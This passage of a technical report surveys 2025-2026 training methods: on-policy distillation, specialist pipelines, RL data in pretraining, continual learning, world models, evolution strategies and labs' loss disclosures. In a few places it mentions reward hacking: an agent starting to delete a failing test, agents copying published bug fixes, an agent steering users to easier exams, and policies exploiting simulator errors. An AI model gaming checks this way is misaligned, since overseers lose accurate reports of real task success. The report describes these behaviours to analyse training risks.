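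The paper also attributes to SFT the loss of coverage that other researchers had attributed to RL. RL alone raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, while RL after SFT raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. SFT can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues found that coverage fell even when RL started directly from Qwen base models. The pretraining data for those models may have included many worked solutions, which could have had a similar effect to SFT.

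In a final experiment, the Harvard group merged the two objectives by applying the average of an RL update and an SFT update at every step. This gave the highest pass@32 of any method that used one worked solution per problem, but a lower pass@1 than RL or SFT alone.

These experiments show that RL can help a model before it finishes pretraining, but they don't show that starting early is a good use of compute at the scale of a commercial model. The pretraining data was 20% mathematics, which probably made school-level problems learnable unusually early.

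### On-policy distillation

In ordinary distillation, such as DeepSeek's transfer of R1's reasoning to smaller models, a student model learns from text that a teacher model has written. That text covers only situations the teacher reached, so the student gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the attempt and the teacher scores every token.

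The per-token objective is to reduce the divergence of the student from the teacher, measured on the student's own outputs:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)=\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid s_t)\big]$$

Here π_θ is the student and π_T is the teacher. The text so far is s_t, and y_t is the token the student writes next. Each token's advantage is the same difference with its sign reversed:

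$$A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$$

Suppose a software agent generates the first token of a command that would delete a failing test. If the student assigned that token a probability of 50% and the teacher assigns it 5%, the advantage is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the student assigned a token 20% and the teacher assigns it 60%, the advantage is log(0.6/0.2), or about +1.1. The advantage is zero when both models assign the same probability.

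*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes this as a one-line change to GRPO that replaces the old advantage with the new one. The change lets the model learn much more from each attempt. Under GRPO, all tokens in a 10,000-token rollout share one advantage, which is zero if every attempt in the group fails. With a teacher, each token gets its own advantage, and the model can learn even from a failed attempt. Training also doesn't require several attempts at the same problem. NVIDIA used 16 attempts per problem in RL for its Nemotron 3 Ultra model but one in distillation, where it tested using more and found no benefit.

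The method needs a capable teacher, though, and it rewards the student for agreeing with that teacher whether or not the task succeeds, so the student can learn the teacher's mistakes. Xiaomi addressed this by adding the usual advantage from task rewards to the one from the teacher, which also gives the student an incentive to surpass the teacher.

Developers disagree on how to compare the student with the teacher. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that judging only the token the student wrote gives noisy updates and often makes training unstable, so DeepSeek compares the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary. NVIDIA tried matching wider distributions and got consistently worse results on some agent benchmarks. *Micius-Flash* (November 2026) describes a model trained with the divergence reversed, so that the average is over the teacher's preferences instead of the student's. This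 also penalises the student for neglecting options that the teacher favours. The companies used different models and data, so their reports don't show which version is best.

### Many specialists, one student

The main use of on-policy distillation in 2026 was to combine specialists. When one RL run covers many kinds of task, each kind gets only a small part of every batch, and improving one skill can damage another. Several developers therefore trained separate models for different fields and merged their skills:

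1. They fine-tune a base model to follow instructions and use tools.
2. They train copies of it as specialists in fields such as mathematics, software and web search, mostly with RL.
3. A single student attempts tasks from all the fields, and the specialist in each field scores the student's tokens.

Xiaomi introduced this pipeline with MiMo-V2-Flash in January 2026. The best teacher came from RL in six of the twelve comparisons in the model's technical report. The student beat that teacher on five of the six benchmarks, usually by less than a point, and trailed it by 0.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. Results on the other six were less consistent. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the student rose from 42.5% to 45.4% but remained below the 51.7% of a teacher trained by SFT. Its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

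DeepSeek went further with V4. Its previous pipeline had ended with RL on a mixture of tasks, and *DeepSeek-V4* says on-policy distillation "entirely replaced" that stage. The final model learned from more than ten specialist teachers. DeepSeek still used RL earlier in the pipeline, training each specialist with SFT and then GRPO.

NVIDIA kept a general RL stage and added two rounds of distillation after it, also with more than ten teachers. New teachers in the second round started from the first round's student. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives the scores at each stage. In the table, GDPval tests professional office tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge and reasoning.

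| Benchmark | After SFT | After general RL | After distillation | Specialist teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.5 | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 34.5 | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| GDPval | 23.2 | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp | 14.3 | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 19.7 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

The post-distillation scores include the effect of a short warm-up, in which the student imitated some of the teachers' training data before distillation began. Without the warm-up, the student reached only 35.3 on GDPval and 33.0 on BrowseComp, so much of the gain on these two tests depended on ordinary imitation.

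NVIDIA's explanation is that a teacher gives useful scores only for attempts similar to those it saw in training. The warm-up brought the student's attempts closer to the teachers'. It hardly helped on Humanity's Last Exam, where the teacher had learned from a large additional set of reasoning examples written by DeepSeek's V4 model, and the student rarely produced similar reasoning. On-policy distillation can therefore adjust what the student already tries, but it is poor at teaching behavior the student almost never produces. RL has a more severe form of this problem when every attempt fails.

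The reports also don't establish how much compute the pipeline saves overall. The last stage is efficient partly because the exploration already happened during the specialists' training. NVIDIA further reduced the compute needed by having the student write only one turn for most agent tasks. This avoids running the tasks from start to finish but may miss mistakes that build up over many turns.

The pipeline has not become universal either. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes distillation from several teachers for the larger of two new NVIDIA models but not for the smaller. Xiaomi returned to a single large RL run on mixed tasks for MiMo-V2.6 and used distillation to broaden the model's abilities. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that each RL step used about 25,000 attempts and that RL for the larger model cost $2.6 million. Its score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks,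 rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during the run. Mixed RL can evidently still work well with large enough batches, so the specialist pipeline looks like a useful way to organise RL rather than a replacement for it.

### RL outputs as pretraining data

RL also produces millions of attempts at tasks, and developers can keep the good ones and train the next base model to predict them. That model then starts RL with a higher chance of success, learns from more of its attempts, and produces better data for its successor.

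NVIDIA's mid-training recipe contains part of this loop. Its agent records total about 39 billion tokens and come from more than a million attempts, some made by earlier teacher models. Singhal and colleagues reserve the best attempts for SFT and use the rest in mid-training. Adding these records raised the SWE-bench Verified score by 3 points over mid-training without them, which is the best available measure of the value of such data.

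Some of this training data also comes from other companies' models. NVIDIA had a Qwen reasoning model write explanations for some of Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining questions, and the model's supervised fine-tuning data includes attempts by models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu AI. When NVIDIA added model-written questions and answers to the last 100 billion tokens of a test run, the base model's score on the GPQA science test rose from 30.8 to 41.9, while mathematics scores barely changed. NVIDIA had used training questions from public benchmarks as examples when generating this data, so some of the GPQA gain may reflect familiarity with the style of such tests.

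Training base models on unfiltered agent records could do harm. If an agent fixes a bug by finding the published fix, the record looks like a success, and a base model trained on it would learn the shortcut before RL began. Singhal and colleagues filter out such attempts. DeepSeek removes mass-produced text from its web data to reduce the risk of model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output gradually lose quality and variety. But it also adds agent data during mid-training, so its concern is unselected text.

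Nobody has yet published a controlled test of the whole loop over several generations of models. If the loop works as intended, it will also make it harder to tell how much progress comes from pretraining and how much from RL. A new base model may predict code better because an earlier model learned through RL to write code, but the gain will show up as an improvement in pretraining.

### Whether the order still holds

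These developments refine the two-stage recipe more than they threaten it. Mid-training still uses prediction to prepare a model for RL. Most specialist teachers go through pretraining and then RL, and their student also starts from a pretrained model. The experiments with early RL began RL sooner, but the models still needed billions of tokens of prediction first to have some chance of success, and the earliest runs were unreliable.

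Across several generations of models, the process is closer to a cycle than to two stages that a developer performs once each. Models learn to predict text, improve through RL, and then supply text for the next model to predict. The term "base model" has also become less precise, since a model with no RL of its own can still have learned from the outputs of models trained with RL.

Adding more agent data to pretraining would not by itself make the distinction between the two stages obsolete, because the model would still be learning by prediction. Stronger evidence would be a leading agent whose developers alternated prediction and RL from early in training until the end, so that no saved version could serve as the base model. They would also need to show that moving all the RL to the end made the agent worse with the same total compute. The Harvard group's averaged updates are a small step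 towards such a test, but they combined RL with SFT on mathematics problems, not with general pretraining.

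## Attempts to replace the recipe, 2025 to 2026

Mid-training and on-policy distillation rearranged the two-stage recipe but kept both prediction and RL. Other researchers wanted to remove part of it. Some proposed training without human data, or letting a model keep learning for as long as people use it. Others proposed having models predict something other than text, or replacing RL with another way of learning from scores. The most radical proposals attracted a great deal of money in 2026, but almost all the measured results came from methods that still start with a pretrained model.

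### Learning from experience instead of human data

David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern RL. Their paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) argues that human data is running out as a source of progress, because developers have used, or will soon use, most of the data that could still improve a strong model, and because no existing text contains discoveries that people haven't made yet. An agent's own experience, the paper argues, has neither limit, because an agent reaches new situations as it improves and so generates more useful data.

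They expect an agent to learn over months or years in one continuous "stream" instead of in short, separate episodes. It would act through sensors, instruments and software as well as conversation, and it might reason in forms quite unlike human language. Its rewards would come from measured results, such as a user's resting heart rate or exam marks, instead of a person's opinion of whether an action looks sensible. A neural network would combine these measurements into a reward that suits the user's goal, and the combination would be corrected gradually based on the user's satisfaction.

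The argument for rewarding measured results is that human raters can't reward a strategy whose value they don't recognise. Silver and Sutton add that a model trained on human reasoning from 1,000 years ago might have explained physical events in theistic terms, and would have needed experiments to improve on those explanations.

This is a good argument for RL with reliable rewards, but it doesn't require dropping pretraining. A pretrained agent can run experiments too, and software agents already learn from test results. The essay's main example is AlphaProof, the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work, and RL then generated 100 million more. Experience can produce far more data than humans supply, but AlphaProof still learned from human examples first.

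Rewards based on measurements also have problems. An agent rewarded for its user's exam marks could steer the user towards easier exams, and the marks may take months to arrive. Using the user's satisfaction to correct the reward brings back the human judgement that the measurements were meant to replace.

The claim that progress from human data was slowing also looks weaker now, because OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster in 2026 than before. But some of that improvement could come from text written by earlier models, which would partly support the essay's view that new data has to come from the models themselves.

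### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, takes a stricter position than Silver and Sutton, who predicted only that agents would learn "predominantly" from experience. The company was formed in London in November 2025, and Silver became a director in January 2026 as he left DeepMind, according to Fortune (2026). In April it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion. Kahn (2026) calls the round the largest seed investment ever in Europe in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Sequoia and Lightspeed led it, Nvidia and Google took part, and a British government fund contributed $20 million, according to FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*

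*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Sequoia partners Huang and Lin, summarises the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." A single agent is to discover everything from basic motor skills to new science by learning from the consequences of its actions in "a world built to teach it". NVIDIA, which is helping to build the training system, adds that the agent will generate its data in a constant loop of acting, observing, scoring and updating. This experience will be quite unlike human language and may require new network designs and training algorithms.

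The company has advertised for a "Simulated Universes Engineer", but Silver has said little about what the simulations contain. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company had no product when it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing in June. By November 26, 2026, the company had published no paper, benchmark result or demonstration, according to FutureSearch (2026).

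The company started large-scale computing only that summer, so this silence isn't evidence that the method has failed. But it means the case for the company rests on AlphaZero and on its staff's earlier work, and that earlier work is mixed evidence. Three of the six cofounders who joined by September had worked on AlphaStar, which needed human games to get started.

### How far AlphaZero's success carries over

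AlphaZero learned chess and Go without training on human games, but its approach relied on several conditions that are rare outside games.

| What AlphaZero had | Formal mathematics | Office work and laboratory science |
|---|---|---|
| An exact, fast simulator | Yes, a proof checker | No |
| An automatic and correct score | Yes, a proof is valid or it isn't | Only for some tasks |
| Early success from random play | Only on very easy theorems | Almost never |
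| An opponent that improves at the same pace | No, so something has to supply theorems of suitable difficulty | No |

At least for software, getting enough practice is a smaller obstacle than getting any successes to learn from. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days. If each game had taken 93 minutes, like the software tasks in Microsoft AI's data, the same number would have taken about 870 years of agent time, or about three days with 100,000 copies running at once. But an agent with random weights would fail all 4.9 million attempts, and RL can't learn from failures alone.

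A developer could get around this with a long series of simulated worlds, each slightly harder than the last. Those worlds would then limit what the agent can discover. An agent can find new proofs because the rules of mathematics determine which theorems are true, but it can't learn how a real protein behaves from a simulator whose builders didn't know. At some point it has to leave the simulation, and Silver and Sutton concede that the game-playing agents "did not leap the gap" to open-ended problems in the real world.

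They think agents can now cross that gap because agents can operate computers and reason about open-ended problems. But the agents that do this can read and write because of pretraining. An agent without human data would first have to learn what a web page is, and to take instructions from people it would have to learn their language from human data.

Ineffable may not need to outperform language models at the tasks they already do. FutureSearch quotes Silver as saying that language, video and code "are in good hands". If his company succeeds first in games or mathematics, the two-stage recipe could remain standard for the agents that most people use.

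### Models that keep learning

Sutton's main complaint is that developers freeze a model's weights before releasing it, so nothing the model does afterwards changes them. In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies, the startup of the programmer John Carmack, and founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes Sutton's view that deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. Oak Lab wants to build an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the founders say their target is a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and stays coherent.

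They want this because of the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. If so, no fixed set of weights can be right everywhere, and an agent can at best approximate the part of the world it is in now and keep correcting the approximation as conditions change. An accounting agent, for example, can't learn in advance how every company keeps its books, but it could learn how one company does so while working there. The founders also call synthetic data "a big mistake", because whatever generates it is simpler than the world.

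Two technical problems make continual learning difficult. The first is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task damages performance on old ones because the same weights serve both. For a small update with learning rate η on a new task, the loss on an old task changes by roughly:

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the new task also helps with the old one. If they point in opposite directions, the loss on the old task rises, and training doesn't correct this unless it includes examples from the old task again.

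The other problem is loss of plasticity. A network that has trained on a long series of tasks can become worse at learning new ones, so that a newly initialised network would learn them faster. This can be a problem even when forgetting the earlier tasks doesn't matter. Many of the network's units may have stopped responding to any input, or its weights may have grown so large that ordinary updates barely change its behaviour.

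Continual backpropagation, an algorithm from Sutton's research group, is designed to keep some of a network's units newly initialized. During ordinary training, it tracks how much each unit contributes to the units after it. At regular intervals, it gives a few of the least useful units new random input weights. It sets their output weights to zero so that the reset doesn't initially disturb the network, and protects them from another reset until they have had time to become useful. In a layer of 1,000 units with a replacement rate of one in 10,000 per step, it would reset one unit every ten steps.

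Sutton says the ideas behind this algorithm make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", which is a stronger claim than the mechanism supports. Resetting unused units restores the ability to learn, but it doesn't protect old knowledge, and a unit that has been idle for months may hold a skill the agent will need again. Showing that forgetting is curable would require a large model that still does well on its earliest tasks after learning for a long time.

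### Whether notes and retraining are enough

The usual reply is that developers can get most of the benefit without a new kind of network. An agent can read its recent history in a long context and store notes about older events, and its developer can regularly retrain it on what it has done. Silver and Sutton's own definition of RL allows an agent to adapt by reading feedback in its context as well as by changing its weights.

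An agent that completes one task of a million tokens on each of 250 working days produces 250 million tokens a year, and a context of one million tokens can hold only 0.4% of them. The agent's notes therefore have to leave out almost everything. Notes work well for facts, such as which supplier sends late invoices, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, and those skills are the main reason to change the model's weights.

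Retraining can teach such skills if it doesn't destroy others, and in one experiment ordinary RL did little damage. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on four tasks in turn, with 200 training problems for each: number puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and yes-or-no questions about a text. By the end, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had risen from 77.5% to 78.3%, while its score for following instructions had fallen from 79.7% to 78.4%. Its accuracy on the earlier training tasks stayed fairly stable.

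One likely reason is that RL trains a model on its own outputs, which keeps it closer to its original behaviour. Hoy and colleagues cite earlier studies that found that forgetting increases as a model moves further from its base, and that training on the model's own outputs helps explain why GRPO preserves old abilities. The experiment shows that training a large model on one task after another doesn't automatically cause forgetting, but it doesn't refute Sutton, because four short tasks are very far from years of work.

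*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) describes 96 robots that learn during deployment. They share a policy built on π₀, a pretrained model for controlling robots. The system records each attempt at a task and its outcome, and a learning algorithm uses a selection of these attempts to update the shared policy. People supply no further demonstrations or corrections. Robots may run different versions of the policy while learning proceeds.

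This is continual learning without a new kind of network. It adds to the two-stage recipe rather than replacing it, because the fleet starts from a pretrained policy and learns from scored attempts. It is unclear whether the same approach would work for an agent that has to learn different things for each of its thousands of users. A shared policy helps the 96 robots because they all do the same job, but one shared by many companies could mix up their different habits.

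### Predicting the world instead of text

A world model predicts what will happen after an agent takes a particular action. Supporters argue that text leaves out much of the physical world, and that an agent with a good world model could plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. It could also practise inside the model, which is safer and cheaper than practising with real equipment.

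LeCun has argued for such models for years and now has a company, AMI, to develop them. FutureSearch describes it as the only other billion-dollar startup by former leading-lab researchers that departs as far from language models as Ineffable does. His preferred design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), doesn't try to predict every pixel of a video. An encoder E turns each observation x into a list of numbers that is meant to keep what matters, and a predictor g learns to forecast the next list from the current one and the action a:

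$$\mathcal{L}=\big\|\,g\big(E(x_t),a_t\big)-E(x_{t+1})\,\big\|^2$$

When a car drives past a tree, the model can learn to predict the car's position without having to predict the movement of each leaf. But an encoder that gives every observation the same numbers would make the loss zero while learning nothing, so training needs an extra condition to rule this out.

Errors accumulate when a policy practises inside a learned simulator. A simulator that predicts each step correctly 99% of the time gets a sequence of 200 steps entirely right only 13% of the time. The policy may also learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, much as policies trained with RLHF exploit the mistakes of a reward model.

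The quality of the simulator can determine whether this kind of practice helps at all. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compares two world models, WorldSync and Ctrl-World, by using each to improve the same robot policies with the same amounts of real interaction, simulated practice and training. The table gives success rates on real robots for three of the four tasks.

| Task | Before | After practice with Ctrl-World | After practice with WorldSync |
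|---|---|---|---|
| Packing boxes | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Placing bread | 76% | 84% | 96% |
| Collecting pens | 72% | 64% | 88% |
| Average | 63% | 63% | 81% |

With Ctrl-World, the average didn't change. Each figure comes from 25 trials and has a standard error of up to 10 points, so the results for single tasks are unreliable. The average gain with WorldSync is probably real, since it is about 2.6 times its standard error. WorldSync also improved the policy on the fourth task. It had done better on WorldEcho, a test of how faithfully a world model responds to the robot's actions. A robot can't learn which action to choose from a simulator that produces convincing video but ignores small differences between actions.

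Developers can also improve the simulator and the policy together. In *VLAW* (2026), data from real attempts corrects the world model, which then helps to improve the policy. This consistently raised performance on several tasks involving a lot of physical contact. But the world model was accurate on the tasks that had supplied the data, and the experiments covered only five task categories.

These approaches keep the idea of a broad first stage. According to *VLAW*, its method should improve as the underlying video models do, and those models are themselves trained by large-scale prediction. If world models replaced text prediction, developers would still first pretrain a model to predict a very large body of data and then train it to act. The data and possibly the loss function would change, and language models would no longer be central.

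### Evolution strategies

The policy gradient asks which tokens to make more likely. Evolution strategies (ES) instead try small random changes to the weights and keep more of the changes that raise the score. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, were the first to make this work on all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. One step goes as follows:

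1. Make N copies of the model and add different random noise ε to the weights of each.
2. Have every copy answer the same questions, always choosing its most likely token, and record its average reward.
3. Convert the rewards to scores Z in the same way that GRPO computes advantages.
4. Move the original weights towards the noise of the better copies and away from the noise of the worse ones.

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Z_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

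Researchers had assumed this would not work for large models, because a random change to billions of parameters should almost never be a useful one. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies of models with a few million parameters. Qiu and colleagues needed only 30 copies. The table shows accuracy on the number game Countdown, with the best result from PPO or GRPO in the third column.

| Model | Before | Best RL result | ES |
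|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2% | 39.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

ES outperformed RL in every case, even though the researchers tuned the RL settings separately for each model and used one set of settings for all the ES runs. ES is also attractive for long tasks because each copy gets one score for everything it does, so the method doesn't have to work out which of 249 turns deserves the credit. It saves a good deal of memory too, because it doesn't compute gradients.

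ES's lead was much smaller when Hoy and colleagues repeated the comparison with a newer model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. On Countdown, the model began at 20.5% and reached 74.5% with GRPO, 75.1% with 100 steps of ES and 78.6% with 300. Across the four tasks tested, 300 steps of ES beat GRPO by 1.5 to 5.2 points. With 100 steps, ES was slightly ahead on three tasks and almost 7 points behind on chemistry. The large gaps in the earlier experiment may therefore reflect how RL performed on those particular models more than how ES performs in general.

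ES also preserved other knowledge less well than GRPO. After training on the four tasks in turn with 100 steps each, the model's MMLU score had fallen by 3.7 points under ES and risen by 0.8 under GRPO. With 300 steps per task, performance on the earlier tasks dropped sharply. ES did better on instruction following, gaining 2.2 points while GRPO lost 1.3.

The cause seems to be that most of what ES does to the weights is random drift. Most directions in a space of billions of dimensions have no effect on the reward, so nothing pulls the weights back along them, and the noise simply adds up. Hoy and colleagues show that the squared length of this drift should be:

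$$\|\Delta\theta\|^2\approx\frac{\alpha^2\,d\,T}{N}$$

Here d is the number of parameters and T the number of steps. With their settings (α = 0.00075, d of about 4 billion, N = 30), the formula gives a length of about 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. The measured lengths were 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO reached similar accuracy while moving the weights by only 1.0 and 1.8. Drift that is harmless to the training task can still disturb the rest of what the model has learned. According to the formula, using more copies reduces the drift, but each extra copy has to attempt the tasks.

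Researchers have so far compared ES with RL on short problems and models with up to 8 billion parameters. Training agents with ES would require each copy of the model to complete long tasks with its own version of the weights, which would be awkward for a model with a trillion parameters. GRPO can generate all its rollouts from one version.

Even if evolution strategies (ES) completely replaced the policy gradient, both stages of the recipe would remain. The model would still learn from reward, since it attempts tasks, receives scores and changes so as to score higher. ES also starts from a pretrained model, and a search with 30 random variations could hardly succeed from random weights.

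### Improving the prompt instead of the model

Another approach uses fewer resources by leaving the model's weights alone and rewriting its instructions. *GEPA* (2025) describes a system in which a language model reads records of attempts, including any written feedback, identifies what went wrong and proposes a better prompt. The system keeps a varied set of prompts that each do best on at least some problems, rather than only the prompt with the best average score, so that a useful idea isn't lost because it fails elsewhere.

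With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, GEPA beat GRPO by an average of 6% across six tasks, and by up to 20%. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts, while GEPA used as few as about 700. A single rewrite of the prompt often brought a large improvement.

This fits Ord's point about how little a model can learn from a pass-or-fail result. From a sentence such as "the second search should use the name found in the first", a model can learn what to do differently, whereas from a reward of 0 it can learn only that something was wrong. The results also weaken the objection, from the January 2022 case for RL, that a prompt has room for only a few examples. GEPA's prompts contain detailed general advice, which makes them a small test of whether stored notes can replace training.

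But 24,000 rollouts is a very small amount of RL. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used over 200 times as many, and its accuracy was still rising late in the run. Prompt improvement looks most useful when attempts are scarce or expensive. A prompt can't make a model much better at carrying out its own instructions, so it can't replace RL's gains in reliability on long tasks. A developer can also use both methods, training a model with RL and then improving the prompt for each job.

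### Robots as a test outside language

Robotics can help show whether the recipe depends on something specific to text. Robots act in continuous space, their attempts take real time, and there is no internet-sized record of motor commands. If pretraining followed by RL worked only because of the internet's text, robot developers should have settled on a different method.

Robot developers have largely settled on the same order of training. The leading designs are vision-language-action models, which take camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction in words, and produce short sequences of movements. Developers pretrain these models broadly, fine-tune them on human demonstrations of particular tasks and then, increasingly, improve them with experience.

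*$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) reports one of the largest practical gains, for a robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence. Its method, Recap, estimates whether each recorded action turned out better or worse than expected, trains the policy with that information, and then conditions it to produce better-than-expected actions. Adding data from the robots' own work more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. Some of the gain may come from human corrections, which Recap can use alongside the robot's own attempts.

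More experience helped some tasks sooner than others. Over two rounds of Recap, throughput on a laundry task rose steadily, by 50% in total. Throughput on box assembly, a longer task, fell after the first round and then doubled after the second. Recap also achieved far higher throughput on laundry than PPO, so a robot developer can benefit from RL without using the standard algorithms for language models.

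*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) gives a cleaner before-and-after comparison. The researchers fine-tuned a policy on demonstrations, then used RL with feedback from a world model to make its actions match the visual outcomes it had planned.

| Real-robot task | After fine-tuning | After RL | π₀.₅, a strong rival policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 22.0% | 68.0% | 56.7% |
| Duck | 95.0% | 100.0% | 85.0% |
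| Push-T | 23.3% | 48.9% | 33.3% |
| Cup | 33.3% | 83.3% | 70.6% |
| Average | 43.4% | 75.1% | 61.4% |

RL added almost 32 points on average, with the largest gains where the fine-tuned policy succeeded only occasionally. The comparison with π₀.₅ is less informative because π₀.₅ didn't get the same RL stage. It was already 18 points better than the new policy had been before RL, so it might have ended up higher still with RL. VLA-JEPA, a policy trained partly with LeCun's kind of objective, averaged only 8.8% in the same comparison. This is weak evidence against his whole approach, since it comes from one implementation on four tasks chosen by another team, but it doesn't support the idea that robotics has already moved to that approach.

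The recipe is weakest in robotics. Even after RL, the best policy in the robot comparison failed a quarter of the time on average, and more than half the time on Push-T. A fleet such as the one with 96 robots, or a learned simulator, can supply the RL stage with more attempts, and in both cases the robots begin with a pretrained policy.

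## What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about each stage in late 2026

Most of the evidence on what pretraining and RL each contribute comes from small models, because leading companies rarely publish data about their own training. Two did in late 2026, during an argument about safety policy. On 22 November, Pachocki released the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. He wanted developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until they could monitor their models better. On 4 December, Kaplan replied with Anthropic's losses and objected that a limit on loss would not account for what RL adds. Their figures also help to show how much each stage has contributed to the leading models.

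### What the loss leaves out

A base model with a lower pretraining loss predicts unseen text better, so it can also compress that text into fewer bits. A thousand tokens take about 1,430 bits at a loss of 0.99 and about 1,100 at a loss of 0.76.

Developers measure loss on the base model, before SFT or RL, so post-training can't change it. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI finds that written-out reasoning doesn't lower the loss either. If two models have the same loss but different benchmark scores, the difference must come from something the loss doesn't capture, probably post-training.

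That inference works best if loss is a good summary of a base model. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data, did equally well on other tasks when their losses matched. But those models shared a training corpus and a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Two commercial models with equal loss on code may have learned from different data, and the mid-training experiments showed that such differences affect how much a model gains from RL.

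### OpenAI's loss from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI has tracked this measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). For GPT-3.5 and later models, OpenAI tests on its internal code, which it keeps out of training.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The loss then barely moved for almost three years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 on this measure. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was an exception at about 0.876. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and by November 2026 OpenAI had models below 0.8. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76.

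In terms of probability, GPT-3.5 typically gave the true next token a 37% chance and GPT-4 gave it 40%. A model with a loss of 0.76 gives it 47%. (These are geometric means, which is what an average of logarithms measures.)

In their analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of the 13 models OpenAI listed, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

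The ratio depends heavily on the earlier period, when most of the improvement came in the single step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. That step lowered the loss by about 0.08, as much as six months of progress at the 2026 rate. The slow average since 2022 combines that step with a long plateau.

Some of the plateau may reflect OpenAI's choices more than difficulty in improving pretraining. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, which suggests OpenAI built all three on the same base model or close relatives. On a chart ordered by release date, using one base model for a year looks the same as failing to build a better one. OpenAI could also have used better methods to make its models cheaper without lowering their loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the losses plotted against training compute, which would show whether this happened.

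These doubts apply more to the ratio than to its recent fall. The drop from about 0.9 to below 0.8 within a year is a larger improvement than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

Anthropic's curve runs from the first Claude model, released in 2023, to three internal models from August, September and November 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes a large drop in loss for the November model. That model also scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, on the company's measure of general ability. Each company tests on its own code, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

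### Models with equal loss and unequal scores

Several OpenAI and Anthropic models form a natural experiment because they differ in ability despite having almost equal losses. The first two columns of figures come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article. The second column is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last column gives the public version, with uncertainty intervals, from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

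| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9–130.6) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9–148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4–139.3) |
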